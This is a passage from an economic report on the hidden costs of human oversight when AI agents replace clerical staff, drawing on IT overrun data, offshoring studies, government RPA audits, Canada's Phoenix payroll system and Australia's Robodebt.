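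As a remedy, Yin and colleagues also propose planting errors deliberately and paying reviewers a bonus for finding them. If 5 per cent of the checked cases contain a planted error, a bonus of about $33 for each one found makes care worth $1 a case to the reviewer. In the example, the expected cost is $30,000 a year, and it does not rise as the agent improves. The company also needs to prepare 1,500 convincing errors a year. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI's output or reusing real errors from the past, but a reviewer who learns to recognise the planted errors could go back to ignoring everything else.

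The paradox matters less in the example than the size of the bonuses suggests. An agent that got 0.3 per cent of cases wrong would make 600 errors a year, which would cost $48,000 if nobody reviewed its work. The company would be far better off with that agent and no reviewers than with the original agent and attentive reviewers. Lost vigilance is a serious problem where a single error could ruin the company, as with the $20 million loss, because the company then needs someone who is still alert after thousands of uneventful cases.

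The argument also assumes that reviewers care only about pay and effort, and that managers cannot see whether they are working. But most office staff earn a salary, worry about being dismissed and take some pride in the job, and software can record whether a reviewer opened the invoice before approving it. A company could test the model directly by planting errors. If salaried reviewers found 60 per cent of the planted errors when the agent was wrong in 3 per cent of cases, and the same share when it was wrong in 0.3 per cent, with pay and monitoring unchanged, the model would not describe those reviewers. Review times alone could not test this, because a person can spend two minutes on a case without reading it.

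AI can make careful work harder to motivate even without becoming more accurate. In the model of Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, a careful worker always succeeds and a merely adequate one succeeds with probability q. To get careful work, the company has to pay for success at least

(effort cost of careful work − effort cost of adequate work) / (1 − q)

If careful work costs a worker $4 of effort and adequate work costs $3, and q is 90 per cent, the company has to pay $10 to get careful work. If an AI tool cuts these effort costs to $3 and $1.50, both kinds of work become easier, but the gap between them grows from $1 to $1.50, so the required payment rises to $15. Fahn and colleagues show that the company may respond by settling for adequate work at lower pay, and that its profits can fall as a result.

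This result depends on AI saving more effort on adequate work than on careful work. Fahn and colleagues cite studies of writing and customer support as evidence for that assumption. A tool that took a reviewer straight to the doubtful line in a contract might instead save more effort on careful work, and the payment would then fall. A business case that uses a careful clerk's present wage may therefore misjudge what a careful reviewer will cost.

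Reviewers also differ in how well they spot errors. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) derive a "verification surplus" with almost the same form as the break-even condition above, but based on the worker's own gains and losses. An error that costs the company $80 may lead only to an awkward conversation for the worker who missed it. In their model, a small difference in the ability to spot errors can determine whether a worker accepts the AI's work unchecked or instead checks it or does the task by hand. A pilot run by the company's best reviewers could therefore give a detection rate that falls sharply when the rest of the staff take over. A gradual decline in checking across a whole workforce, with no such jumps between individuals, would be evidence against the model.

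### Why forecasts might err in one direction

Reviewers' incentives explain why oversight might cost more or achieve less than expected, but not why the person writing the forecast would fail to anticipate this. Economists usually explain that failure by psychology or office politics.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to forecast a project from its own plan and neglect how similar projects turned out. For example, the plan for an AI agent that processes invoices doesn't account for a supplier changing its invoice layout and accuracy dropping for three weeks. Nobody could have predicted that specific problem, but some problem like it was likely.

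Moderate optimism about several figures can produce a large error, because some of them are multiplied together. Suppose the team in the example sets five figures 20 per cent too low: the cost of a check, the error rate, the cost of a missed error, the cost of a caught error and the maintenance bill. Each guess might seem reasonable, but together they lower the forecast cost of oversight and errors by 29 per cent and raise the NPV by $0.9 million.

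Approved projects would tend to cost more than forecast even if the forecasters were unbiased. Suppose ten departments propose agents, and their cost estimates are too high or too low at random. The company will tend to approve the proposals with the lowest estimated costs, which are more likely to be underestimates. A finance director who looked only at approved projects would see a consistent undercount and might wrongly blame the departments for it.

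Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, uses the term "strategic misrepresentation" for planners deliberately understating costs or overstating benefits to win approval. An agent's sponsor can easily understate the cost of oversight, because nobody can yet disprove a forecast that the review rate will fall to 5 per cent. By the time the company discovers the understatement, the clerks have left and it has little choice but to pay for the reviewers. A department head who stands to lose twenty staff has the opposite incentive, to exaggerate how much supervision the agent will need.

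The planning fallacy and strategic misrepresentation call for different remedies. Honest optimists should forecast better once they see the record of similar projects, but a sponsor who is shading the figures will find a reason why the record does not apply. The planning fallacy should make cost forecasts too low even when no approval depends on them, while strategic misrepresentation should make the underestimates largest where approval is in doubt and lead too many projects to promise returns just above the hurdle rate. Total overruns on earlier IT projects show whether forecasts tend to be too low, but not whether the errors were deliberate. If projects came in under budget as often as over it, that would be evidence against both explanations.

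### The argument that business cases undervalue automation

Forty years ago, the best-known complaint about business cases for automation was that they were too pessimistic. Robert Kaplan, an accounting professor at Harvard, made it in *Must CIM Be Justified by Faith Alone?* (1986). CIM is computer-integrated manufacturing, in which computers coordinate the machines in a factory. His main example was Yamazaki, a Japanese toolmaker that spent $18 million on such a system. The system cut machines from 68 to 18 and workers from 215 to 12, but the return was below 10 per cent a year, counting only the savings that accountants could easily measure.

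Kaplan accepted discounting but thought companies did it badly. Many used discount rates well above their cost of capital, which penalised projects whose benefits arrived late. They assumed that without a new system their business would continue as before, although rivals who automated would take their customers. They also left out benefits that were hard to measure, such as better quality, shorter delivery times and the ability to switch products quickly. Leaving out a benefit because its size is uncertain means valuing it at zero, which Kaplan pointed out is usually a worse guess than a rough estimate.

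He advised calculating the NPV without these benefits and then asking how large they would have to be to make up any shortfall. The cautious finance department that valued the agent at −$0.43 million would find that the project needs another $113,000 a year, or 57 cents a case. The managers could then discuss whether answering customers at night, or clearing a backlog without overtime, is worth 57 cents a case. Here they would not need to, because the department had left out the cost of the clerks' errors and supervisors, which was $2.50 a case.

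Kaplan's argument about high discount rates applies less to agents than to factory systems, because agents tie up less money. At a rate of 15 per cent, the example's final NPV would still be $1.2 million. Kaplan's point about rivals seems stronger today, since a competitor can buy the same agent within weeks. If prices then fall, keeping the clerks becomes less profitable than assumed in the business case.

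Noble (1989), in *Techniques for Cost Justifying CIM*, wrote that many companies had in fact refrained from using computer-integrated manufacturing because such a complex and risky investment was hard to justify on cost. He recommended changing the techniques used to justify it. That helps a good project whose benefits are hard to measure, but it also makes it easier for a sponsor to misrepresent a bad one. Kaplan's case would weaken if companies reviewed projects they had approved for expected gains in quality and flexibility and found that those gains never came or were too small to cover the shortfall.

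In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) give a reason why the benefits might arrive late. A major new technology requires investment that official statistics largely miss. If a firm takes ten of its hundred employees off their normal work for a year to redesign its procedures, output falls by a tenth while the wage bill stays the same. The firm looks less productive, although those ten people have made something valuable. In later years the new procedures raise output, and because the statistics never recorded them as an investment, productivity growth looks better than it is. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like the letter J.

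The missing investment can be large. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted US data for the intangible investment that goes with computer hardware and software, and found that the level of productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than the official figure.

Oversight of a new agent may be partly an investment of this kind. Suppose the company in the example checks every case in the first year. That costs $1 million, and the company loses about $106,000 on the agent that year, even after allowing for the extra errors caught. If the reviewers' notes help the technicians halve the error rate to 1.5 per cent, the company can check only 5 per cent of cases from the second year on. The five-year NPV is then $1.8 million, compared with $1.5 million from light checking throughout. If the notes lead to no improvement and the company goes back to checking 15 per cent, the NPV is $0.9 million.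 The first year's accounts are the same in both cases. A manager who projected them forward would cancel the project in either case. A manager who assumed that costs always fall would keep paying for full review long after it had stopped producing useful lessons.

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for a J-curve in individual businesses, using surveys of American manufacturers run with the Census Bureau for 2017 and 2021. At first, an increase of one standard deviation in the index of AI use was associated with 1.33 per cent lower productivity. A method designed to isolate cause and effect gave a loss of about 44 per cent, but for businesses on the margin of adopting AI rather than typical users. Growth was stronger later. Among younger plants, the same increase in AI use was associated with about 2 per cent higher labour productivity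 growth between 2017 and 2021.

The early losses seem to have been mostly real. McElheran and colleagues found that plants held more half-finished goods, bought robots and shed workers, which suggests costly disruption more than a failure of measurement. At older plants, about half of the productivity loss was associated with abandoning management practices that had been working well. A business case that assumed savings from the first day would have missed these losses. It might also have missed a gain elsewhere in the company, because McElheran and colleagues estimate that belonging to a firm that used AI at other sites raised labour productivity by roughly 40 per cent at plants that did not use it themselves.

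The length of the dip is uncertain because the study's surveys did not record the year each plant adopted AI. The later gains apply only to businesses that survived, so they overstate what a company deciding today should expect. The study also covered the predictive AI of 2017 to 2021, installed in factories, whereas an office agent needs no new production line but may behave differently with every new model.

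A company can test whether its early spending on oversight was an investment by recording the hours of oversight per thousand cases and the number of errors that get through. If it was, the hours should fall without a rise in errors. If the hours are just as high in the third year as in the first, the spending was a running cost, and the business case should have included it in every year.

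## What earlier IT, offshoring and software-robot projects cost

Before AI agents, companies delegated office work to large computer systems, suppliers abroad and software robots. Researchers and auditors have compared some of the forecasts for these projects with what happened. None of the projects involved overseeing an AI agent. Offshoring probably comes closest, because a company that sends work abroad still has to explain the task, check the results and fix mistakes.

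### Building IT systems

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 IT projects that finished between 2002 and 2014. The data for about half came from US government agencies through freedom-of-information requests, and the rest came from 29 organisations, some of them consultancies with many clients. For 4,677 of the projects, the researchers could divide the actual cost by the forecast in the final business case.

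The median ratio of actual to forecast cost was 1.0, so the typical project cost about as much as its sponsors had forecast. The mean was 1.8 because a minority of projects went far over budget. In the worst case, a small job to customise workflow software had a budget of $1,500 and cost $425,000.

In total, 1,870 projects (40 per cent) went over budget, and 495 (11 per cent) cost more than twice the forecast. The original article gave the share costing more than twice the forecast as 26.5 per cent of observations, which readers could easily mistake for a share of all projects. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues explained in *Author's clarification* (2023) that this percentage is 495 out of the 1,870 projects that went over budget.

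Above a ratio of 2, the overruns follow a power law, a pattern in which extreme values are rare but far less rare than under a bell curve. Among the projects that cost more than twice their forecast,

share with a ratio above x = (2 / x)^1.3

The article's exponent of 2.3 describes how densely projects cluster at each ratio, while the exponent for the share of projects above a given ratio is one lower, at 1.3. Of the projects that cost at least twice their forecast, the formula predicts that about 41 per cent cost at least four times the forecast and 12 per cent cost more than ten times. In the real data, even more projects exceeded ten times.

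A tail like this makes the average unreliable. With an exponent of 2.3, the projects in the tail have an average ratio of 2 × 1.3 / 0.3, or about 8.7. They are 11 per cent of all projects but contribute about 0.9 to the overall average of 1.8, as much as all the others combined. If the exponent were 2.2, the average in the tail would be 12, and if it were 2.4, it would be 7. At 2 or below, the formula gives no finite average. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found exponents below 2 when they fitted only the more extreme overruns, and concluded that an average cost overrun for IT projects "does not exist". The 4,677 projects do have an average, but the single worst project, at 280 times its budget, adds 0.06 to it. In a company with fifty projects, that project would add 5.6.

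The tail also causes trouble for anyone setting a contingency. The same formula gives the budget a company would have needed for a chosen chance of not exceeding it:

| Chance of staying within budget | Budget needed, as a multiple of the forecast |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 |
| 95% | 3.6 |
| 99% | 12 |

The estimates in the data typically included a contingency of no more than 15 per cent. No company can set aside twelve times the cost of every project, so it has to limit the worst losses another way, such as by releasing money in stages and stopping a project that has used up its share.

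A company's own past projects may not show the risk of a large overrun. If one project in nine or ten costs twice its budget and the projects are independent, about a third of companies with ten past projects will have had no such overrun.

For the twenty clerks in the previous section, the agent was expected to cost $600,000 to build, and the final forecast gave an NPV of $1.47 million. If the agent cost 1.8 times as much to build as expected, the NPV would fall to about $990,000. The NPV would reach zero if the build cost were 3.4 times the forecast, and about one IT project in twenty exceeds its budget by that much. An agent that a company rents by the task carries much less of this risk. The imaginary company in Forrester's Salesforce study could have spent ten times its $40,500 set-up cost and still had an NPV of more than $1.8 million.

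The costs in these data exclude maintenance, operation and later reinvestment, which is a serious limitation for the question of oversight. Reviewers' pay and the cost of correcting errors mostly come after launch, so a project with a ratio of exactly 1.0 could still need twice the supervision its sponsor forecast. Canada's Phoenix payroll system started paying people wrongly after it went live, and damage of that kind would barely show up in these figures. The overruns are evidence about the initial outlay in the NPV formula and only indirectly about the yearly costs that follow.

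Flyvbjerg and colleagues also left out cancelled projects, because organisations seldom record their final costs. Of the 367 firms they approached, 29 agreed to take part, and only organisations that kept formal records of forecasts and results could contribute. The researchers think both kinds of selection make the sample look better than IT projects in general, which seems likely, though nobody knows by how much.

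Government projects did worse on average than business projects, with a mean ratio of 2.1 against 1.4, but the medians were close and the tails, where the extreme overruns fall, did not differ significantly. Private companies therefore have little reason to dismiss extreme overruns as a public-sector problem.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that extreme overruns happen when parts of a system depend on one another. They simulated projects with 300 components. About half had no other components depending on them, and one had 75. In each run, a randomly chosen component overran and passed the overrun on to everything that depended on it. After 5,000 runs, the cost ratios also had a tail consistent with a power law, although it began at a ratio of about 29 instead of 2. The simulation assumed that overruns are passed on in full, and the researchers say they have not tested their explanation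 on real projects. If the explanation is right, an agent that works across email, purchasing and payment systems is riskier to build than one that summarises documents for a person to read.

### Correcting a forecast with other projects' results

Flyvbjerg's preferred remedy for bad forecasts is reference class forecasting, which is meant to counter the planning fallacy. The forecaster finds finished projects similar to the new one, works out how far each missed its forecast, and adjusts the new estimate enough to give the project a chosen chance of staying within budget.

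How much a company should add to an IT project's budget depends on how sure it wants to be of staying within it. In the IT data, the median project was on budget, so a company that wants an even chance needs to add nothing. For a 90 per cent chance, it has to add about 110 per cent. Adding the average overrun of 80 per cent to every budget would be too much for most projects and hardly any help with the worst.

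The official British adjustments for optimism bias apply the same idea. The starting adjustment for software projects, which adds 200 per cent to costs, would have covered the overruns on about 94 per cent of the projects in the data. The reduced adjustment of 28.6 per cent, for a team that manages its risks well, would have been too small for between 11 and 40 per cent of them. The smaller figure is safe only if good risk management prevents the large overruns, and the data can't show whether it does.

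An adjustment of this kind also works poorly when the forecast omits a cost, because it multiplies only the costs listed. The simplest forecast for the twenty clerks listed $600,000 for building the agent and $120,000 a year for running it. Tripling both, the largest official adjustment, adds about $2.1 million in present value. The omitted costs of review, errors and maintenance came to about $3.2 million, so the adjustment would have covered only two-thirds of them. It would cover less for an agent with a small set-up cost.

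A fair test of the method would compare two groups of similar projects, one approved on adjusted forecasts and the other on unadjusted ones, and include projects that managers cancelled. It would need to measure more than overruns, because a department that adds 200 per cent to every estimate will rarely exceed its budget but may reject good projects, and staff may spend money simply because the budget allows it. Sponsors who expect the adjustment may also start from a lower figure. The IT data can't provide this test, because most of the forecasts were "most likely" estimates with little contingency. The data do show that ordinary experience didn't solve the problem, since overruns were no smaller at the end of the 13 years than at the beginning.

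Choosing a comparison group is the hard part of estimating an agent's costs. Past software projects may be suitable for estimating the cost of building one. To estimate the cost of supervising it, a company would do better to use the hours its staff spent supervising an earlier agent, per thousand cases, if it recorded them. Otherwise, the closest comparison is with other kinds of delegated work.

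### Sending work abroad

A bank that moves software work to India can see the difference in wages at once. It may be slower to notice how much work its own staff still have to do. Dibbern, Winkler and Heinzl (2008), in *Explaining Variations in Client Extra Costs between Software Projects Offshored to India*, examined six projects at a large German financial company and counted as extra costs all the time, effort and resources the client spent beyond its payments to the supplier. They found four kinds, and each has a plausible counterpart in work with an AI agent:

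| Extra cost | In an offshored software project | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and design | Defining what the software has to do | Writing instructions, including rules for unusual cases |
| Knowledge transfer | Teaching the supplier's staff how the business works | Preparing documents and examples for the agent |
| Control | Making sure the supplier's work meets the client's aims | Monitoring the agent and reviewing its output |
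| Coordination | Fitting the supplier's work together with the client's | Handling escalations and handovers to other departments |

These costs were much higher when a project required detailed knowledge of the client's procedures and systems. The supplier's programmers didn't know the business, so somebody had to explain it to them or write very detailed specifications. A stricter contract would not have saved that time, and the costs mostly arose without any sign that the supplier was taking advantage of the client. The extra cost was smaller, but did not disappear, if the supplier had worked on related projects for the client before. Turnover among the supplier's staff increased it.

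An agent's instructions stay in a file that every copy of it can use, unlike a programmer's knowledge, which the company loses when the programmer leaves. The cost per case of explaining the business should therefore fall as volume grows. But a new model version may resemble staff turnover if it responds differently to the old instructions and the company has to test everything again.

Six projects at one company can show what kinds of cost arise, but not how large they usually are. *Uncovering the Hidden Costs of Offshoring* (Larsen, Manning and Pedersen, 2013) is the best source on size. It analysed 531 cases of offshoring by 183 American and European firms, covering work that included IT services, call centres and engineering. In about half the cases the firm set up its own foreign office, and in the other half it hired an outside supplier. Managers reported their expected and achieved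 savings as percentages of total costs, and the researchers calculated the difference.

The average shortfall was 6.7 percentage points. If a firm expected to cut the cost of a task from $100 to $60, a shortfall of that size would mean the task actually cost about $67. That would be 11 per cent more than forecast, but still a third less than before.

Underestimation was common but often small. Of the cases, 52 per cent had no shortfall, 27 per cent fell short by up to 10 points, and 21 per cent fell short by more than that. Among the cases that fell short, the average works out at about 14 points.

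This measure is close to the one needed for AI agents because it compares savings on the whole activity. In principle, it already accounts for the supervisors and mistakes the firm had before it moved the work. But it doesn't separate the cost of control from other unexpected costs, such as rising wages in the new location.

Including pay, supervisors and errors, the twenty clerks cost the company $1.7 million a year. If the agent's savings fell short by the same 6.7 points, the company would save roughly $114,000 a year less than forecast, and the agent's NPV would fall from $1.47 million to about $1.0 million. The 14-point shortfall would lower it to about $560,000, and the project would lose money only if the shortfall exceeded about 23 points. If forecasts for agents are about as wrong as forecasts for offshoring were, a project with a comfortable margin would usually still be worthwhile,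 but one that had only just cleared its hurdle rate often would not.

Larsen and colleagues then looked at which forecasts went wrong. After allowing for other differences, the shortfall was 6.7 points larger for each point of complexity, which suppliers rated on a five-point scale. Most tasks in the sample differed by less than a point, so a typical difference in complexity went with a shortfall about three points larger. The shortfall also grew by about one point for each step on a five-point scale of how important cheaper labour was as a reason for the project. Many business cases for agents have the same motive. All the factors together explained only 11 to 13 per cent of the variation in the full sample, so a finance director could not have used them to identify the bad forecasts with any confidence.

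Firms that had been offshoring for longer did not have significantly smaller shortfalls overall, but experience did weaken the effect of complexity. Among firms with their own foreign offices, each one-unit increase in operational complexity (based on the numbers of countries, services and employees involved) added 2.1 points to the shortfall before any allowance for experience, and each year of experience reduced that effect by only 0.06 of a point. For outside suppliers, the evidence that experience helped was even weaker. Having already installed two agents is not enough reason by itself for a company to expect an accurate forecast for its third.

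Firms that used outside suppliers fell short of their expected savings by an average of 7.9 points, compared with 5.3 for firms that kept the work in their own offices. The two groups achieved similar savings, but the firms that hired suppliers had expected more. Suppliers' sales staff may have encouraged those higher expectations, though the study did not test this. Forecasts for AI agents promoted by vendors may deserve the same suspicion.

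The study's measure has flaws that could bias it in opposite directions. Larsen and colleagues deleted the few cases in which savings exceeded expectations, which makes forecasts look more biased than they were. They also relied on managers to remember what they had expected, and a manager who remembers expecting less than they did will report too small a shortfall, or none. Reported shortfalls were about 0.4 of a point smaller for every month since the project began. Firms may have solved their early problems, or managers may have forgotten how much they had hoped to save.

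The result is also hard to reconcile with earlier, less favorable findings. Dibbern and colleagues cite research from 2004 in which about half of offshore projects either saved nothing or raised costs. Larsen and colleagues report that even the worst projects in their sample achieved a quarter of the expected savings. Firms may have improved since then, but managers whose offshoring had failed may also have been less willing to answer the survey. The average of 6.7 points is probably too low for offshoring as a whole.

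Errors in forecasting costs can also harm the work itself. *Failing to Estimate the Costs of Offshoring* (Larsen, 2016) surveyed Danish and Swedish firms and found that larger errors went with worse performance in the offshored activity. Larsen's explanation is that managers divert time and money from the work to deal with the unexpected costs. The cause could partly run the other way, since an operation that performs badly will also cost more than planned. The association was weaker where the task was self-contained, with fixed rules for handing work over, and stronger where people in both countries had to keep talking to each other. Coding standard invoices is more like the first kind of task. An agent that negotiates with suppliers about disputed bills would need regular contact with the purchasing and legal departments, so underestimating the cost of supervising it would be more likely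 to harm its work.

Offshoring differs from using agents in ways that affect both cost and risk. An offshoring supplier employs its own supervisors, and the client pays for them in the contract price. The supplier's staff can ask what an ambiguous instruction means, and the supplier may have to compensate the client for serious mistakes. An agent's vendor will often provide neither supervisors nor compensation, so the customer has to do more of the oversight. But an agent works in the customer's own time zone and language, and distance and language helped make offshoring forecasts less accurate.

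### Keeping software robots running

Robotic process automation (RPA) looks more like AI agents to a finance department, because its business case is usually based on hours of clerical work saved. The robots cost less to build than ordinary software, but they depend on other programs staying the same. If a robot copies an invoice number from the third box on a screen and the software company adds a box above it, the robot may stop or copy the wrong number. Changed passwords, new file formats and differences between computers cause similar problems.

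Staff therefore still have to handle the cases that the robot can't finish. If a clerk used to spend m minutes on each case, and a share e of the cases now comes back and takes a clerk x minutes, the saving per case is

m − e × x

Suppose a clerk used to spend five minutes on each case. A robot now handles the cases, but one in ten comes back to the clerk and takes 15 minutes, because the clerk has to find out how far the robot got. The robot saves an average of 3.5 minutes per case, or 70 per cent of the old time. A forecast that assumed five minutes for each returned case would have put the saving at 90 per cent. If a third of cases came back, the robot would save no time.

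Case volume also matters because of repairs. If a technician spends 40 hours a month keeping this robot working, that adds about 15 seconds to each case at 10,000 cases a month and nearly five minutes at 500. At the lower volume, the company would have done better to leave the work with the clerk.

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) built some software robots that had too little work to do. It reported in March 2022 that 14 robots were saving 13,644 hours of work a year. The HUD Office of Inspector General's *HUD's Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective* (2023) put the real saving at about 1,015 hours, or 7 per cent of the claim. Only seven of the robots were in use. Of the other seven, two had been abandoned without ever being used, three were finished but idle, and two were part of another robot and should not have been counted separately.

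Two forecasts made up more than four-fifths of the claimed hours. One robot was meant to save 9,100 hours a year by summarising financial reports for an audit. It took about three years to build, and by then staff had processed the transactions by hand. The office thought it might save about 952 hours if anyone needed it again. Another robot was meant to save 2,100 hours by emailing a survey to grant recipients. HUD reduced the robot's functions during development, and the expected saving fell to 24 hours. The department's technology office kept reporting the original forecasts for both robots.

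HUD did not track the full cost of any robot, but the inspectors obtained contractors' costs for three of them. The last column divides these by the hours each robot would have saved over five years of use:

| Robot's task | Contractors' cost | Expected hours saved per year | Cost per hour saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminding staff about security training | $489,885 | 100 | $980 |
| Reassigning employees' roles in an IT system | $408,238 | 316 | $260 |
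| Notifying grant recipients by email | $104,811 | 80 | $260 |

The inspectors thought the department's existing spreadsheet and email programs could probably have sent the training reminders. Officials gave up on the third robot after more than a year, because it offered no significant advantage over an ordinary mail merge. These costs do not include HUD's own staff, software licences or the computers the robots ran on.

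HUD's main error was to overestimate the benefits. The training-reminder robot cost about half a million dollars, was expected to save only 100 hours a year and had never gone into use. Even a perfect forecast of supervision and repair costs would not have made it worthwhile. The inspectors also found that HUD had spent too little on oversight to notice the overestimate. Two employees managed the programme alongside other jobs. The system could record what every robot did, but nobody had noticed that it wasn't storing the records centrally. As a result, the technology office did not know that two of the robots it was reporting as active were not working, or that another was running on a system meant only for testing.

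Low spending on oversight can therefore make an automation project look better, both by keeping the reported cost down and by leaving the original estimate of savings unchallenged. The HUD programme spent little on supervision, so a company that used its spending as a guide would underestimate how much supervision robots need.

The department also relied on contractors for development and repairs. The contract cost about $1.2 million in its first year, and the department let it end in March 2022. Its own staff had little training and could not properly maintain robots that stopped working or needed changes. A business case would make the same mistake if it counted five years of savings but only one year of a repair contract.

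HUD's case is unusually bad, and inspectors tend to write most about programmes with problems. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages buildings and purchasing for the US government, had a much larger programme and a reputation for success. It reported in 2020 that more than 70 robots were freeing over 240,000 hours a year, roughly the working time of 120 people. In GovernmentCIO Media & Research's *GSA's RPA Success Story Provides a Template for Widespread Agency Adoption*, the programme's manager said the average was about 3,400 hours per robot, against a target of 2,000.

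The agency's inspectors audited the programme and reported in November 2023 that GSA had no evidence for its claimed savings. According to the GSA Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (2026), they had recommended that the agency measure the hours saved in a way auditors could check and record what each robot cost to develop. The review found in June 2026 that GSA had taken appropriate action on both. It checked the agency's procedures but did not recalculate the savings, so the real figure could still be close to 240,000 hours or far below it.

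The unaudited figures had already influenced how people judged other programmes. Nine months before the GSA audit, the HUD inspectors had cited two agencies as signs of what robots could achieve. One was the GSA, which by then claimed that more than 100 robots had saved 430,000 hours, a figure the inspectors noted they hadn't checked. The other was the US Treasury, where nearly 100 robots had saved more than 65,000 hours. A manager writing a business case would reach very different conclusions depending on which agency served as the model.

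A separate audit found that GSA had also failed to follow its own security rules for checking that its robots operated "securely and properly", according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The first recommendation in the audit report, *GSA Should Strengthen Security Its Robotic Process Automation Program*, was to make sure that the monitoring controls were well designed and in place. Any savings calculated before that work was complete would have left out part of the cost of running the robots safely.

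Two much-quoted statistics about software robots are weaker evidence than these audits, and neither shows how much to budget for repairs. The claim that 30 to 50 per cent of RPA projects fail comes from a 2016 paper by EY. The range was the consultancy's impression from its own experience with companies' initial projects, and the paper also gave advice on how to avoid failure. The claim that only 3 per cent of organisations have "scaled" their robots comes from a 2017 Deloitte survey, which counted those with 50 or more. A small company that needs only five robots and runs them profitably would not count as having scaled.

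An AI agent should avoid some of the costs of these robots. It can often find an invoice number after the screen changes, and it can read an email that doesn't match any template, so fewer cases should come back to staff and technicians should have fewer breakdowns to repair. But a robot that stops is easy to notice. One of HUD's robots kept running and reportedly produced inaccurate results, and its user was considering doing the work by hand again. An agent that adapts to every change on the screen is more likely to keep running and produce wrong results, and someone has to check its work to find the errors.

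## Cases where staff were removed and the costs later counted

Case histories can show when managers might have noticed that a forecast was wrong and how they responded. The two best-documented cases are government projects, Canada's Phoenix payroll system and Australia's Robodebt scheme for recovering welfare payments. Phoenix was customised commercial payroll software and Robodebt applied fixed rules to tax records, so neither used an AI agent. But in both cases, the forecast savings depended on removing people who had been catching errors. Companies' experience with AI is more recent, and much less of it is public.

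### Phoenix and the pay advisers

In 2009 the Canadian government began replacing a 40-year-old payroll system that served 290,000 employees. *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, 2018) puts the budget at C$310 million and the expected saving at about C$70 million a year from 2016–17, which would have paid back the budget in about four and a half years. Most of the saving depended on employing fewer pay advisers, the specialists who process pay, answer employees' questions and correct errors. The government cut about 1,200 adviser jobs in 46 departments and agencies and replaced them with 460 advisers and 90 support staff at a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick.

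The forecast depended on how many employees one adviser could look after. The average had been 184, and the department in charge expected it to reach 200 once the advisers worked in one place and 400 once they had Phoenix. By July 2015, seven months before the launch, the department knew that the advisers in Miramichi could handle only about 150 each, largely because many experienced advisers had not moved there and their replacements were still learning. At that rate, the 184,000 employees assigned to the centre needed about 1,230 advisers, slightly more than the number of posts the government had abolished. The executives running the project did not hire more advisers or revise the expected savings.

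Phoenix also weakened a second check. Departments were supposed to review each payment before it went out, but the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017) found that they often could not, because their access to the system was restricted. They might learn only at the last minute when the system would be available, and have to review payments in the evening or at a weekend. Staff in Miramichi then had to correct any error the departments missed, and their queue was already growing.

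The system went live in two waves, in February and April 2016. In the auditors' sample, 62 per cent of employees received the wrong pay at least once in the 2016–17 financial year. By June 2017, the centre had about 494,500 unprocessed requests, and departments reported more than C$520 million in uncorrected errors, made up of C$228 million owed to underpaid employees and C$295 million owed by overpaid ones. By then the government had hired, reassigned or planned to add nearly 1,400 people to deal with the problems, more than the 1,200 whose posts it had cut. It expected the repairs to cost C$540 million over three years.

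In June 2025, a senior official put the cost of fixing Canada's Phoenix payroll system at C$5.1 billion, according to iNFOnews' *Fixing problems with Phoenix payroll system cost taxpayers $5.1 billion* (2025). Canadian HR Reporter's *Feds extend 800 term contracts to brace for wave of public service exits* gives a lower departmental estimate of C$4.8 billion. The promised saving of C$70 million a year would take about 70 years to cover either figure.

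In 2017, a comparison with Queensland Health, an Australian state health department, would have given a better forecast. The department had launched a faulty payroll system for 78,000 employees in 2010, and the auditors reported that it had spent more than C$1.2 billion on recovery in the following years, or about C$15,400 per employee. At the same cost per head, the total for Canada's 290,000 employees comes to C$4.5 billion. This estimate may be close to the actual cost partly by luck, since it rests on a single project. But the C$540 million plan was almost certain to be too low anyway, because it left out the cost of making Phoenix work as originally intended, as the auditors pointed out at the time.

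The Government of Canada's *Phoenix pay system expenditures, 2024–25 ($ millions)* breaks down the C$937.5 million spent that year, nine years after the system's launch. Extra capacity at the pay centre, satellite offices and client support cost C$316.2 million, and additional pay work in departments cost C$146.1 million. Both items paid for people to do work that the business case had expected to disappear. Together they were the largest expense, at 49 per cent of the total and more than six times the yearly saving in the original plan. Software fixes and improvements cost C$224.8 million.

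Pay has become more accurate since 2017. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026), briefing material from the department that runs the payroll, reports that accuracy was 98.4 per cent at the end of 2025 and that the queue has shrunk by 65 per cent since its peak in January 2018. But if 1.6 per cent of payments were wrong and the errors fell at random, about a third of employees would have at least one error over a year of 26 paydays. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) reports a similar figure for 2024–25: 29 per cent of employees had an error in their basic pay or in the extra pay for temporarily filling a more senior post. Staff still do most of the processing. In the month to 25 March 2026, they handled 79,000 transactions manually, while automation handled 25,000.

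Automation cannot account for the whole C$5 billion, because keeping the old arrangement would also have become more expensive. The previous system was failing, and departments were losing experienced advisers faster than usual. Even so, the savings forecast was wrong by a wide margin before Phoenix was switched on.

### Robodebt and the missing review

The Australian government expected a package of welfare measures in its 2015–16 budget to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Most of the saving was to come from the scheme later known as Robodebt, which looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. A computer compared the income recipients had reported with tax records. Staff had previously investigated any differences, but the new scheme required recipients to explain them. The system could calculate a debt by spreading a person's annual income evenly across the year.

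If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a tax year and lived on benefits in the second, averaging makes it look as if they earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing. They then appear to have claimed benefits they were not entitled to. An employee who asked for payslips would have seen the mistake.

Much of the saving came from removing that employee. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, reported that the scheme could start as many cases in a week as staff had previously handled in a year. At the old pace, the government could not have pursued nearly enough people to reach its target. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, later called the removal of human intervention a key factor in the harm the scheme caused.

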